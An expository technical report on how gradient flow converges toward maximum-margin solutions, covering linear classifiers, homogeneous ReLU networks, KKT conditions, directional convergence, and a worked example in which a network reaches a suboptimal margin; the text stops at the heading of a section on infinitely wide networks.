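# When gradient flow finds the largest possible margin in wide neural networks

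## Margins, gradient flow and linear classifiers, to 2018

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes. A neural network usually does this by computing one number for each input and using its sign to choose the class. Modern networks often have far more adjustable numbers, or weights, than training examples. Many settings of the weights then label the whole training set correctly but can give very different labels to new inputs. *Implicit bias* is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one particular kind of solution even though its objective does not favour that kind.

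This report concerns the solution with the largest margin. The margin of a classifier measures, roughly, how far it stays from a mistake on its worst training example. For linear classifiers, gradient descent on a standard loss is known to approach the largest possible margin whenever the data allow a positive one. Less is known about neural networks. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer also converges to the largest margin possible for a network of its kind, provided that two quantities converge during training. Later work has tried to remove that condition. We cover the linear case first because the argument for networks follows the same outline but breaks down at one identifiable step.

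### Classifiers, losses and gradient flow

The training set has $n$ examples, each pairing an input $x_i$, a vector of $d$ numbers, with a label $y_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier computes a number $f(x)$ and gets example $i$ right exactly when the example's margin, $m_i = y_i f(x_i)$, is positive. The margin of the classifier is the smallest $m_i$ in the training set.

A linear classifier computes $f(x) = w \cdot x$, with one weight per input coordinate. A two-layer ReLU network computes

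$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j \max(0,\, a_j \cdot x).$$

Each term is one hidden neuron. It computes a weighted sum $a_j \cdot x$ of the input, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative (the "rectified linear unit", or ReLU), and multiplies the result by an output weight $b_j$. The width $k$ is the number of neurons. Neurons often also have a threshold. Chizat and Bach append a constant 1 to every input, which makes the threshold one more entry of $a_j$.

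Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an example. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ and the exponential loss is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the example's margin. The two are nearly equal on well-classified examples (both are about 0.0067 at $m = 5$) but far apart on badly misclassified ones (at $m = -5$, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss about 148). In the long run, only the loss at large positive $m$ matters for the margin, so the formulas below use the exponential loss, which is simpler. The training loss $R(\theta)$ is the sum of the losses over all examples, where $\theta$ denotes all the weights.

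Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient of $R$. Gradient flow is its limit for infinitely small steps, a curve that satisfies

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla R(\theta).$$

Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a survey, that many theorems concern gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse than gradient descent. Many of these theorems extend to gradient descent, usually with small steps.

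### Why a margin needs a norm

Multiplying the weights of a linear classifier by ten leaves the sign of every prediction unchanged but makes the margin ten times larger. The raw margin can therefore be made arbitrarily large, so comparing two classifiers by it is meaningless. Dividing the margin by the Euclidean norm $\|w\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, removes this dependence on scale. For a linear classifier that gets every training example right, the result is the distance from the separating plane to the nearest training example.

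Networks need one more idea. A model is homogeneous of degree $L$ if multiplying all its weights by $c > 0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. A linear classifier has degree 1. The two-layer ReLU network has degree 2, since each term contains one factor from $a_j$ and one from $b_j$, and ReLU passes a positive factor straight through. A deeper ReLU network without thresholds has degree equal to its number of layers, as Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, point out. The normalised margin then divides out exactly the growth that comes from scaling:

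$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i f(x_i)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

The global maximum margin is the largest value of $\bar\gamma$ that any network of the given kind, of any width, can reach on the data.

A large margin matters because it is linked to low error on new inputs. If the inputs have more coordinates than there are examples, infinitely many directions $w$ separate the training data, but only some of them predict new cases well. Classical bounds in learning theory guarantee low test error for linear classifiers with a large normalised margin, regardless of the number of weights. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) bounds the test error of the maximum-margin classifier on data from two noisy clusters and extends the bound to logistic regression trained by gradient descent. Margin-based bounds also exist for neural networks,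 but Vardi doubts whether they are tight enough to explain how much data suffices in practice.

### Why the weights must grow without bound

Training data are linearly separable if some $w_*$ gives every example a positive margin, so that a linear classifier can get them all right. On such data the training loss has no minimum. It is positive at every finite $w$, because each term $e^{-m_i}$ is positive, but scaling up $w_*$ drives every margin to infinity and the loss towards zero. The gradient is also nonzero at every finite $w$, because moving in the direction of $w_*$ raises every margin and so lowers the loss. Gradient flow therefore never comes to rest at a finite point.

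For gradient flow a few lines turn this into rates. Write $z_i = y_i x_i$ for the signed examples, suppose none is longer than 1, and let $\gamma > 0$ be the largest normalised margin that a linear classifier can reach. The gradient of the exponential training loss is

$$-\nabla R(w) = R(w) \sum_i q_i z_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{-m_i}}{\sum_j e^{-m_j}}.$$

The numbers $q_i$ are the *dual variables*. They are positive, they sum to one, and they fix the share with which each example enters the gradient. The sum $\sum_i q_i z_i$ is thus an average of the signed examples. Its length is at most 1, and at least $\gamma$, because every $z_i$ reaches at least $\gamma$ in the maximum-margin direction and so does any average of them. Since the loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla R\|^2$, its speed of descent lies between $\gamma^2 R^2$ and $R^2$. Integrating gives

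$$\frac{1}{R(0)^{-1} + t} \;\le\; R(t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{R(0)^{-1} + \gamma^2 t}.$$

The loss falls as $\Theta(1/t)$. No example can have a margin above $\|w\|$, so $R \ge e^{-\|w\|}$, and the upper bound on the loss then gives $\|w\| \ge \log(R(0)^{-1} + \gamma^2 t)$. The weight norm also has an upper bound of the same logarithmic form. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) gives this short proof for the averaged loss, and it works unchanged for the sum.

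As the weights of a linear classifier grow, the dual variables concentrate on the examples with the smallest margin, which then dominate the gradient. This concentration recurs throughout the theory. With two examples whose margins are 1 and 1.5, the second has a dual variable of about 0.38. Multiplying the weights by ten raises the margins to 10 and 15 and reduces the second example's dual variable to about 0.007.

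The other feature is a by-product of the same arithmetic. A sum of exponentials is dominated by its largest term, so $\log(1/R)$ nearly equals the smallest margin, and it falls short of it by at most $\log n$. Dividing by the norm gives the smoothed margin that Lyu and Li use,

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\log (1/R(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

which lies within $\log n / \|\theta\|^L$ below the normalised margin. With a thousand examples $\log n$ is about 6.9, so once $\|\theta\|^L$ passes 700 the two differ by less than 0.01. The minimum in the normalised margin has kinks wherever two examples tie for last place. The smoothed margin has none, and it is a function of the very loss that training reduces. Lowering the loss and raising the margin are therefore related activities, though the growing norm in the denominator keeps them from being the same one.

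### The maximum-margin theorem

A loss that goes to zero says nothing yet about direction, since every separating direction allows it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, settled which one gradient descent takes. Let $\hat w$ be the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot z_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

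This is the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard method that predates the theorem by decades. Shortest at fixed margin is the same as largest margin at fixed length, so $\hat w$ points in the direction of the largest normalised margin, which equals $1/\|\hat w\|$. The theorem states that the weights of gradient descent behave as

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every separable dataset. Dividing by the norm, the direction of $w(t)$ converges to the direction of $\hat w$. The proof needs linearly separable data, a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail (the logistic loss qualifies) and a sufficiently small step. The starting point can be anything.

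The heart of the argument is easiest to see if one grants that the direction of $w(t)$ has some limit $w_\infty$. The margins then grow in proportion to $w_\infty \cdot z_i$, and the exponential does its work: any example whose margin in the limiting direction exceeds the smallest one loses its share of the gradient altogether. What remains is a non-negative combination of the examples at the smallest margin, the support vectors. The weights are an accumulation of all past gradients, and since they grow without bound, the starting point and the early gradients contribute a vanishing fraction. So $w_\infty$ itself must be a non-negative combination of support vectors. Rescaled so that its smallest margin is 1, it satisfies

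$$\hat w = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_i = 0 \ \text{ unless } \ \hat w \cdot z_i = 1.$$

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions of the margin problem, the first-order conditions that any solution must meet. In the linear case they are also sufficient, for a reason discussed below.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose the weights are $g(t)\,\hat w$. The support vectors then have margin $g$, so the gradient has size proportional to $e^{-g}$, and $g$ grows at the rate $e^{-g}$ up to a constant factor. The solution is $g = \log t$ plus a constant. To avoid assuming the limit direction, Soudry and colleagues substitute $\hat w \log t$ into the update rule and show that the leading terms cancel and that the increments to the remainder have a finite sum. Their first version covered almost all datasets, excluding only degenerate ones in which a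 support vector has $\alpha_i = 0$. On those datasets the remainder can grow, but only like $\log\log t$, and the direction still converges.

Their illustration has four support vectors in the plane: $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$ with label $+1$, and the two opposite points with label $-1$. The maximum-margin direction is the diagonal, with a margin of $\sqrt 2$. They added twelve random points away from the margin and started gradient descent from the origin. The norm grew logarithmically, the loss fell like $1/t$, and the angle to the diagonal shrank as slowly as predicted. Adding momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, did not change the results qualitatively.

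The limiting direction does not depend on where gradient flow starts. With squared loss, by contrast, gradient flow on an underdetermined linear problem that has an exact fit converges to the solution nearest its starting point. However, the theorem concerns only the limit of infinite time.

Convergence to the maximum margin also depends on the exponential tail. If the loss instead decays like $1/m^p$, an example with margin $m$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $1/m^{p+1}$. Two examples whose margins are in the ratio one to two then contribute in the ratio $2^{p+1}$ to one, however large the weights become. The example with the larger margin never drops out of the gradient, so the limit need not be a combination of support vectors. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent does not in general reach the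 maximum margin with polynomial tails, but that it does with a broad family of tails that decay faster than any polynomial, under assumptions about convergence of directions.

Similar results appeared earlier for boosting, which builds a classifier by adding up many simple ones. The boosting algorithm AdaBoost in effect reduces the exponential loss by changing one weight at a time, and it tends to produce a large margin relative to the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, Telgarsky (2013) proved that multiplying AdaBoost's step sizes by a small constant yields approximately the largest such margin, with either the exponential or the logistic loss.

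### How slow the convergence is

Since the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded while the norm grows like $\log t$, the error in direction and the gap between the current normalised margin and the largest one both shrink like $1/\log t$. Soudry and colleagues give a construction showing that this rate is tight for the direction. Halving the error means squaring the number of steps, so $1/\ln t$ is about 0.07 at a million steps and about 0.036 at a trillion. Reaching an error of 0.01 would take on the order of $e^{100}$ steps, more than $10^{43}$. Over the first million steps, the loss falls by a factor of roughly a million.

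These rates leave out the constant in front, which can be large. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, proved a rate of $\ln n / \ln t$ for the exponential loss with a constant step, and used a small dataset to show that the $\ln n$ factor cannot be removed in general. Up to a choice of sign, the dataset has one signed example at $(0.1, 0)$ and $n - 1$ copies of $(0.2, 0.2)$. The maximum-margin direction is the first axis, and only the single example is a support vector. Early in training, the copies supply nearly all of the gradient. Starting from zero, they move the weights along the second axis, eventually by at least $\ln n - \ln 2$. No example moves the weights back, so this displacement is permanent, and its effect on the direction shrinks only as the weights grow logarithmically along the first axis.

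The slowness has noticeable effects in practice. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the reported weight norm doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on those images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory for linear classifiers predicts that error and loss can diverge in this way, because growing weights make the classifier more confident even about the held-out examples it still gets wrong, and the loss on each of these grows like $\log t$. Someone who stopped training when the held-out loss began to rise would have stopped too early.

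The experiment is weaker evidence that a growing margin helps. By epoch 400, when 0.07% of the training images were still misclassified, the held-out error was already 9.1%, and the next 3,600 epochs lowered it by 0.2 percentage points.

Vardi cites a result by Shamir that the linear classifier generalises well after far fewer steps than it needs to approach the limit, because it already has a sufficient margin on a large enough portion of the data. Bao proved that the cosine between the weights and the maximum-margin direction reaches about $\gamma$ early in training, or about $\sqrt\gamma$ on favourable data. For $\gamma = 0.1$ these cosines are 0.1 and 0.32, or angles of 84 and 72 degrees, so the guaranteed alignment is weak. Bao's simulations show much closer alignment than the proof guarantees, and explaining the difference is an open problem.

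### Why a stationary point suffices in the linear case

The theorem's proof showed only that the limit meets the first-order conditions. In general, a point can meet these conditions and still be a poor local solution, or not a solution at all. For linear classifiers, however, any point that meets them is a global solution, which can be shown in three steps.

Suppose $\hat w = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i$ meets the KKT conditions, and let $v$ be any other vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Then

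$$\hat w \cdot v = \sum_i \alpha_i\, (z_i \cdot v) \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i = \sum_i \alpha_i\, (z_i \cdot \hat w) = \|\hat w\|^2.$$

The inequality holds because $v$ satisfies the constraints and no $\alpha_i$ is negative. The equality holds because $\alpha_i$ is zero for every example on which the margin of $\hat w$ exceeds 1. Since $\hat w \cdot v$ is at most $\|\hat w\|\,\|v\|$, we have $\|v\| \ge \|\hat w\|$. No vector that satisfies the constraints is shorter than $\hat w$, so $\hat w$ has the largest margin.

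The algebra works because the problem is convex, meaning that the set of admissible points contains the straight segment between any two of its members and the objective is bowl-shaped. Each constraint $w \cdot z_i \ge 1$ restricts $w$ to a half-space, the intersection of half-spaces is convex, and the squared norm is bowl-shaped. In a convex problem, every stationary point is a global optimum. The algebra also relies on linearity, since the margins of $\hat w$ and its competitor $v$ are computed with the same vector $z_i$, however far apart the two are.

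The dual variables offer a second way to see that the limit is optimal, one that will matter for wide networks. Choose any non-negative shares $q_i$ that sum to one. For every direction $u$ of length 1,

$$\min_i\, u \cdot z_i \;\le\; u \cdot \sum_i q_i z_i \;\le\; \Big\|\sum_i q_i z_i\Big\|,$$

since a minimum never exceeds an average. Each choice of shares therefore puts a ceiling on the margin of every linear classifier, and the lowest of these ceilings equals the largest margin exactly. In the planar example above, equal shares on $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$ give the average $(1, 1)$, whose length is $\sqrt 2$. The diagonal direction attains a margin of $\sqrt 2$, so nothing can beat it. Ji and Telgarsky showed that gradient descent on the weights induces at the same time a descent method on the dual variables, and that this second method lowers the ceiling to its minimum.

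### The question for networks

Some of this carries over to networks. On data that a homogeneous network can fit, the loss can again approach zero only as the weights grow, and the dual variables are again largest for the examples with the smallest margin. Soudry and colleagues extended their theorem to a ReLU network in which only one layer of weights changes, provided that the loss goes to zero and that after some time no neuron switches between its zero and positive branches on any training example. The output is then linear in the trainable weights, so the theorem for linear classifiers applies.

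When both layers of a two-layer network are trained, the margin problem is to find the smallest $\|\theta\|$ for which every example has a margin of at least 1. This problem has the same form as before but is no longer convex. Take a single example $x = 1$ with label $+1$ and a network of two neurons. If the first neuron has $a_1 = b_1 = 1$ and the second has zero weights, the output is 1 and the constraint holds. Swapping the two neurons gives a network with the same output and norm, as it does in any network with several neurons. Halfway between these two networks, all four weights equal 0.5, so the output is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ and the constraint fails.

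The three-step proof fails for networks at its first inequality. In a network, the gradient of the example's margin with respect to the weights takes the place of $z_i$, and this gradient changes with the weights. Local conditions at a stationary point $\hat\theta$ therefore don't bound the margin at distant weights. Lyu and Li proved that gradient flow on homogeneous networks still leads to KKT points of the margin problem, but there the KKT conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a global maximum.

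The remaining question is when gradient flow on a non-convex problem still ends at the global maximum margin. The answer may depend on the width of the network, the initial weights, the activation function and the data.

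## Homogeneous networks and stationary points of the margin, 2019 to 2020

Some of gradient flow's guarantees for linear classifiers extend to homogeneous networks. Besides convergence to KKT points, Lyu and Li proved that the smoothed margin of such a network never decreases once the network fits its training data well enough. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, then proved that the weights converge to a single direction. Neither result guarantees that the final margin is the largest possible, and it can be smaller even with a training set of two examples.

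### The theorem and its conditions

Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient flow needs the following:

- The network's output is homogeneous of some degree $L > 0$ in the weights. Thresholds in the first layer preserve homogeneity, but thresholds in later layers break it.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as the exponential and logistic losses do.
- At some time $t_0$ the training loss, summed over the examples, is below 1 for the exponential loss or below $\log 2$ for the logistic loss.
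- The output is regular enough for the chain rule to hold along the training path. ReLU networks meet this condition even though ReLU has a kink.

The condition on the loss guarantees that the network classifies every example correctly. If a sum of positive terms $e^{-m_i}$ is below 1, each term is below 1, so each margin $m_i$ is positive. The converse fails, since two examples with margins of 0.5 contribute about 0.61 each, for a total of 1.21. The theorem therefore applies to the late phase of training and does not establish whether training reaches it.

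From $t_0$ onwards, three things hold. The smoothed margin $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases, and it strictly increases whenever the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ is changing. The loss goes to zero and the weight norm to infinity, so the smoothed and the normalised margin converge to the same value. Finally, every limit point of the direction, meaning every direction to which the path keeps coming arbitrarily close, is the direction of a KKT point of the problem

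$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_i(\theta) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

As with linear classifiers, solving this problem is the same as maximising the normalised margin. The theorem has no condition on the network's width or initial weights. Lyu and Li also proved a version for gradient descent with small finite steps, but it requires a smoother network than a ReLU network.

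### Why the smoothed margin never decreases

The proof splits the motion of the weights into a radial part, which changes their length, and a tangential part, which changes their direction. We write $\rho = \|\theta\|$ for the length and $\hat\theta = \theta/\rho$ for the direction, and use the exponential loss $R = \sum_i e^{-m_i}$. Gradient flow moves the weights with velocity

$$\dot\theta = \sum_i e^{-m_i}\, \nabla m_i(\theta).$$

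Homogeneity gives the radial part exactly. Differentiating $m_i(c\theta) = c^L m_i(\theta)$ with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ yields Euler's identity, $\theta \cdot \nabla m_i = L\, m_i$. Hence

$$\rho\,\dot\rho = \theta \cdot \dot\theta = L\nu, \qquad \nu = \sum_i e^{-m_i} m_i.$$

The tangential part has speed $\rho\,\|d\hat\theta/dt\|$. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras

$$\|\dot\theta\|^2 = \dot\rho^2 + \rho^2\,\Big\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\Big\|^2.$$

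The logarithm of the smoothed margin is $\log\log(1/R) - L\log\rho$. Since the loss falls at the rate $\|\dot\theta\|^2$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma = \frac{\|\dot\theta\|^2}{R\log(1/R)} - \frac{L\dot\rho}{\rho}.$$

The last term equals $\dot\rho^2/\nu$, because $\dot\rho = L\nu/\rho$. For the term before it, note that no single $e^{-m_i}$ exceeds $R$, so every margin is at least $\log(1/R)$ and therefore $\nu \ge R\log(1/R)$. This lower bound is positive exactly when $R < 1$, which is where the condition on the loss enters. Substituting,

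$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\|\dot\theta\|^2 - \dot\rho^2}{\nu} \;=\; \frac{\rho^2}{\nu}\,\Big\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\Big\|^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

Radial motion lowers the loss and raises the norm, and the loss falls by at least enough to offset the larger norm. Tangential motion lowers the loss without changing the norm, so the whole decrease is a net gain.

The normalised margin can decrease temporarily, because it depends only on the worst example while the flow depends on all of them. These decreases are small late in training, because the normalised margin exceeds the smoothed one by at most $\log n/\rho^L$. After any time $t$, it therefore cannot fall more than $\log n/\rho(t)^L$ below its value at $t$.

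The radial part also shows that the loss goes to zero. Keeping only $\dot\rho^2$ in the rate at which the loss falls, and expressing $\rho$ through $\tilde\gamma$, Lyu and Li obtain

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac1R \;\ge\; L^2\,\tilde\gamma(t_0)^{2/L}\,\Big(\log\frac1R\Big)^{2-2/L}.$$

For $L = 1$ the right-hand side is a constant and the loss falls like $1/t$, as for a linear classifier. In general, Lyu and Li proved, with matching upper and lower bounds, that the loss falls like $1/(t(\log t)^{2-2/L})$ and the norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$. For a two-layer ReLU network, where $L = 2$, these rates are $1/(t\log t)$ and $\sqrt{\log t}$.

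### What the KKT conditions require

A weight vector $\theta$ that satisfies the constraints is a KKT point if there are numbers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \nabla m_i(\theta), \qquad \lambda_i = 0 \ \text{ unless } \ m_i(\theta) = 1.$$

These are the conditions from the linear case with $\nabla m_i(\theta)$ in place of $z_i$, so $\theta$ now appears on both sides. Where a ReLU's input is zero and the gradient doesn't exist, any average of the gradients at nearby points can be used instead. For a single ReLU, this allows any slope between 0 and 1.

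Every solution with the largest margin is a KKT point. This can fail in problems with badly shaped constraints, but Euler's identity rules that out here because it implies that lengthening $\theta$ raises every margin. Lyu and Li also found that if the gradients at a KKT point $\theta$ are held fixed and used as the inputs of a linear classifier, then $\theta/L$ is the exact maximum-margin solution for those inputs. A KKT point therefore has the largest margin that its own features allow, though other features might allow a larger one.

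The flow approaches such points because the smoothed margin cannot rise forever. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the weights and their velocity, so that $\tan\varphi$ is the ratio of tangential to radial speed. With $\log\rho$ instead of $t$ as the clock, the inequality for the smoothed margin becomes

$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{d\log\rho} \;\ge\; L\tan^2\varphi.$$

The smoothed margin is bounded above while $\log\rho$ grows to infinity, so $\varphi$ must come close to zero at arbitrarily late times. At such a time $\theta$ is nearly a positive multiple of $\sum_i e^{-m_i}\nabla m_i$, so the stationarity condition nearly holds. The exponential weights of all examples whose margin exceeds the smallest have almost vanished, so the condition on the $\lambda_i$ also nearly holds. Lyu and Li showed that such times occur near every limit point of the direction and that the approximate KKT points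 converge to an exact one.

The argument gives very weak guarantees at finite times. Suppose $L = 2$ and the smoothed margin can still grow a hundredfold. The integral of $\tan^2\varphi$ over $\log\rho$ is then at most 2.3, so the angle is guaranteed to drop below 10 degrees at some point only if the norm grows by a factor of $e^{74}$. No practical training run comes near this, since the norm grows only like $\sqrt{\log t}$. The flow may align far sooner than the bound guarantees.

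In Lyu and Li's experiments, the margin rose slowly. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step. With a constant step size, the network fitted the data after about 100 epochs. Its normalised margin (the margin divided by the product of the layers' norms) kept rising after that, but was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they enlarged the steps as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. The margin also rose in a version with thresholds in every layer, to which the theorem does not apply. These runs support the claim that the margin grows, but the largest possible margin is unknown, so one cannot tell how close they came to it.

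### Convergence to a single direction

Lyu and Li's theorem allows the direction of the weights to move forever among several KKT points. They gave an example of this with a smooth homogeneous function of three weights, where every training example has the margin $\rho^L(1 - f(\hat\theta))$. The function $f$, adapted from a known counterexample called the Mexican hat, is zero on the equator of the sphere of directions and positive elsewhere. Near the equator, its slopes twist around the sphere infinitely often. Gradient flow that starts on a certain spiral stays on it, so the direction circles the sphere forever while approaching the equator, and every point of the equator is a limit point. The margin still converges because all these points have the same normalised margin.

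Ji and Telgarsky proved that this cannot happen in networks built from standard homogeneous layers. They added one condition to Lyu and Li's, that the output be a definable function of the weights. The curve that $\hat\theta$ traces on the unit sphere then has finite length, so the direction converges, and so does the normalised margin of every example.

Requiring functions to be definable excludes infinite oscillation. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets that includes the solution sets of all polynomial equations and is closed under unions, intersections, complements, products and projections. Its subsets of the real line must all be finite unions of intervals and points. A function is definable if its graph belongs to such a collection. The sine function is not definable, as *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out, because it is zero at infinitely many isolated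 points. A definable function of one variable is eventually increasing, decreasing or constant, which *Neural Network Learning and Quantum Gravity* (2024) describes as having regular tails.

Most networks meet this condition, because ReLU, max-pooling and convolutional layers are definable, and so is any composition of them. The exponential in the loss is also definable, because the logician Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that some o-minimal structure contains both the exponential function and the polynomials. The Mexican hat function is not definable because, on a straight path towards the equator, its twisting slopes make $f$ oscillate infinitely often around a smooth curve.

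The proof needs definability to bound how far the direction travels. Without it, the direction could travel infinitely far while the smoothed margin rose by a finite amount, with smaller and smaller gains per unit of distance. For definable functions, the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality prevents this by giving a lower bound on the slope that depends on the gap between the function's current value and its limit. For example, if the smoothed margin rises at a rate of at least $\sqrt g$ per unit of distance whenever it is $g$ below its limit, the remaining distance is at most $\int_0^g ds/\sqrt s = 2\sqrt g$, which is finite. Ji and Telgarsky proved a similar bound with a general increasing function of $g$ in place of $2\sqrt g$. Earlier versions of the inequality excluded either ReLU or the exponential function, so they had to prove new ones for functions with kinks and an unbounded domain.

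Ji and Telgarsky also proved a stronger result, called *alignment*, in which the angle between the weights and the negative gradient of the loss converges to zero. It holds for networks whose gradients with respect to the weights are locally Lipschitz, and so have no jumps. Squared ReLU networks meet this condition, but ReLU networks do not. Lyu and Li had shown only that the angle is small at some late times. It could grow again in between, because the smoothed margin approaches a minimum over examples, which has kinks, and near a kink a small change in the weights can sharply change the gradient's direction. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out by showing that the suitably scaled length of the gradient of $\log(1/R)$ converges, whereas it would have to increase if the angle grew again.

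For deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no activation in between, alignment implies that the product of the matrices converges in direction to the maximum-margin linear classifier. Ji and Telgarsky also proved approximate global margin maximization for two-layer squared-ReLU networks of finite width, but they needed an extra condition on how well the neurons cover the possible directions.

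Ji and Telgarsky tested directional convergence on CIFAR10 with a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, without thresholds. They also tested DenseNet, which their theorem does not cover because it has thresholds and skip connections (links that bypass layers). In both networks, the normalised margins of the training examples settled as the loss fell. However, Ji and Telgarsky could not say whether infinitely wide networks are definable, so their theorem does not establish the directional convergence that Chizat and Bach assume.

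### A stationary point with a poor margin

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) combines the two results to show that if the training loss of a homogeneous ReLU network falls below 1 at some time $t_0$, gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point. Because the smoothed margin never decreases after $t_0$, the final normalised margin is at least the smoothed margin at $t_0$. This lower bound is positive but can be tiny. For a two-layer network with a loss of 0.99 and a squared weight norm of 100 at $t_0$, it is about 0.0001.

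A network can satisfy the KKT conditions without having the largest possible margin, as a small example shows. The example uses a two-layer ReLU network without thresholds and two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ of length 1 in the plane, 140 degrees apart, both with label $+1$. The *mass* of neuron $j$ is $|b_j|\,\|a_j\|$, and we compare networks whose masses sum to 1.

One option is to put all the mass in a single neuron that has a positive output weight and points halfway between the inputs. It makes an angle of 70 degrees with each input, so both margins are $\cos 70° = 0.342$. Another is to use two neurons with mass 0.5 each, one pointing along $x_1$ and the other along $x_2$. The inputs are 140 degrees apart, which is more than a right angle, so each neuron outputs 0.5 on its own input and zero on the other, and both margins are 0.5.

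No network does better. As in the linear case, any weighted average of the margins puts a ceiling on the smallest one. With weights of 1/2 and 1/2, a neuron of mass 1 in direction $u$ contributes at most

$$\tfrac12\max(0,\, u\cdot x_1) + \tfrac12\max(0,\, u\cdot x_2)$$

to the average. If $u$ activates the neuron on only one input, this score is at most 0.5. If it activates the neuron on both, the score is $\tfrac12\, u\cdot(x_1 + x_2)$, which is at most $\cos 70° = 0.342$. Neurons with negative output weights only lower the average. No direction scores above 0.5, so no way of spreading the mass does either, and 0.5 is the global maximum.

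These are margins per unit of mass. The normalised margin instead divides by the squared weight norm, and a neuron of mass $\mu$ has $\|a\|^2 + b^2 \ge 2\mu$, with equality when $\|a\| = |b|$. This halves both numbers, to 0.171 for the bisector and 0.25 for the global maximum.

The bisector solution is nevertheless a KKT point. Let $e$ be the unit vector along the bisector, and take one neuron with $a = s\,e$ and $b = s$, where $s^2 = 1/\cos 70°$, so that both margins equal 1. The gradient of margin $i$ is $b\,x_i$ with respect to $a$, and $a\cdot x_i = s\cos 70°$ with respect to $b$. Since $x_1 + x_2 = 2\cos 70°\, e$, choosing $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1/(2\cos 70°) \approx 1.46$ gives

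$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, b\, x_i = s\,e = a, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i\, (a\cdot x_i) = s = b.$$

Both multipliers are positive and both constraints are tight, so all the conditions hold. They still hold if the network also has any number of neurons with zero weights.

Gradient flow reaches this point if all neurons start on the bisector with positive output weights. Write $a_j = \alpha_j e$ with $\alpha_j > 0$. By symmetry both inputs have the same margin $m$ and hence the same share in the gradient, so

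$$\dot a_j = 2\cos 70°\, e^{-m}\, b_j\, e, \qquad \dot b_j = 2\cos 70°\, e^{-m}\, \alpha_j.$$

The velocity of $a_j$ points along $e$, so every neuron stays on the bisector. The sum $\alpha_j + b_j$ of each neuron's two weights grows without bound, and their difference $\alpha_j - b_j$ shrinks to zero. If the two weights are equal from the start, the smoothed margin is exactly $0.171 - 0.693/\rho^2$. It rises throughout training, as Lyu and Li's theorem requires, and stays below 0.171.

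The shortfall grows with the angle between the inputs. The maximum stays at 0.5 per unit of mass, while the bisector gives 0.087 at 170 degrees and 0.0087 at 179. Vardi and colleagues used two similarly placed inputs to show that a KKT point can be worse than the optimum by any factor, and that random initial weights can lead to such a point with positive probability.

Extra width alone does not help. If every neuron lies on the bisector, a network with a million neurons reaches the same normalised margin as a network with one neuron. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025) proved a general version of this in *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem*. They replace one neuron with several copies of itself, scaling both weights of each copy by a factor $c_j \ge 0$ with $\sum_j c_j^2 = 1$. Under this replacement, a KKT point of the small network becomes a KKT point of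 the larger one, and the gradient-flow path of the small network becomes a path of the larger one.

The score of a neuron's direction shows why the neurons stay in place. As a neuron turns from the bisector towards $x_1$, its score first falls from 0.342 to 0.321 at 20 degrees, where the neuron stops being active on $x_2$. The score then rises, exceeding its starting value after about 23 degrees and reaching 0.5 at $x_1$. As long as the two inputs have equal shares in the gradient, the flow turns a neuron with a positive output weight back towards the bisector if it starts within 20 degrees of the bisector, and towards $x_1$ if it starts just beyond that.

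## Infinitely wide networks as a convex problem, from 2018

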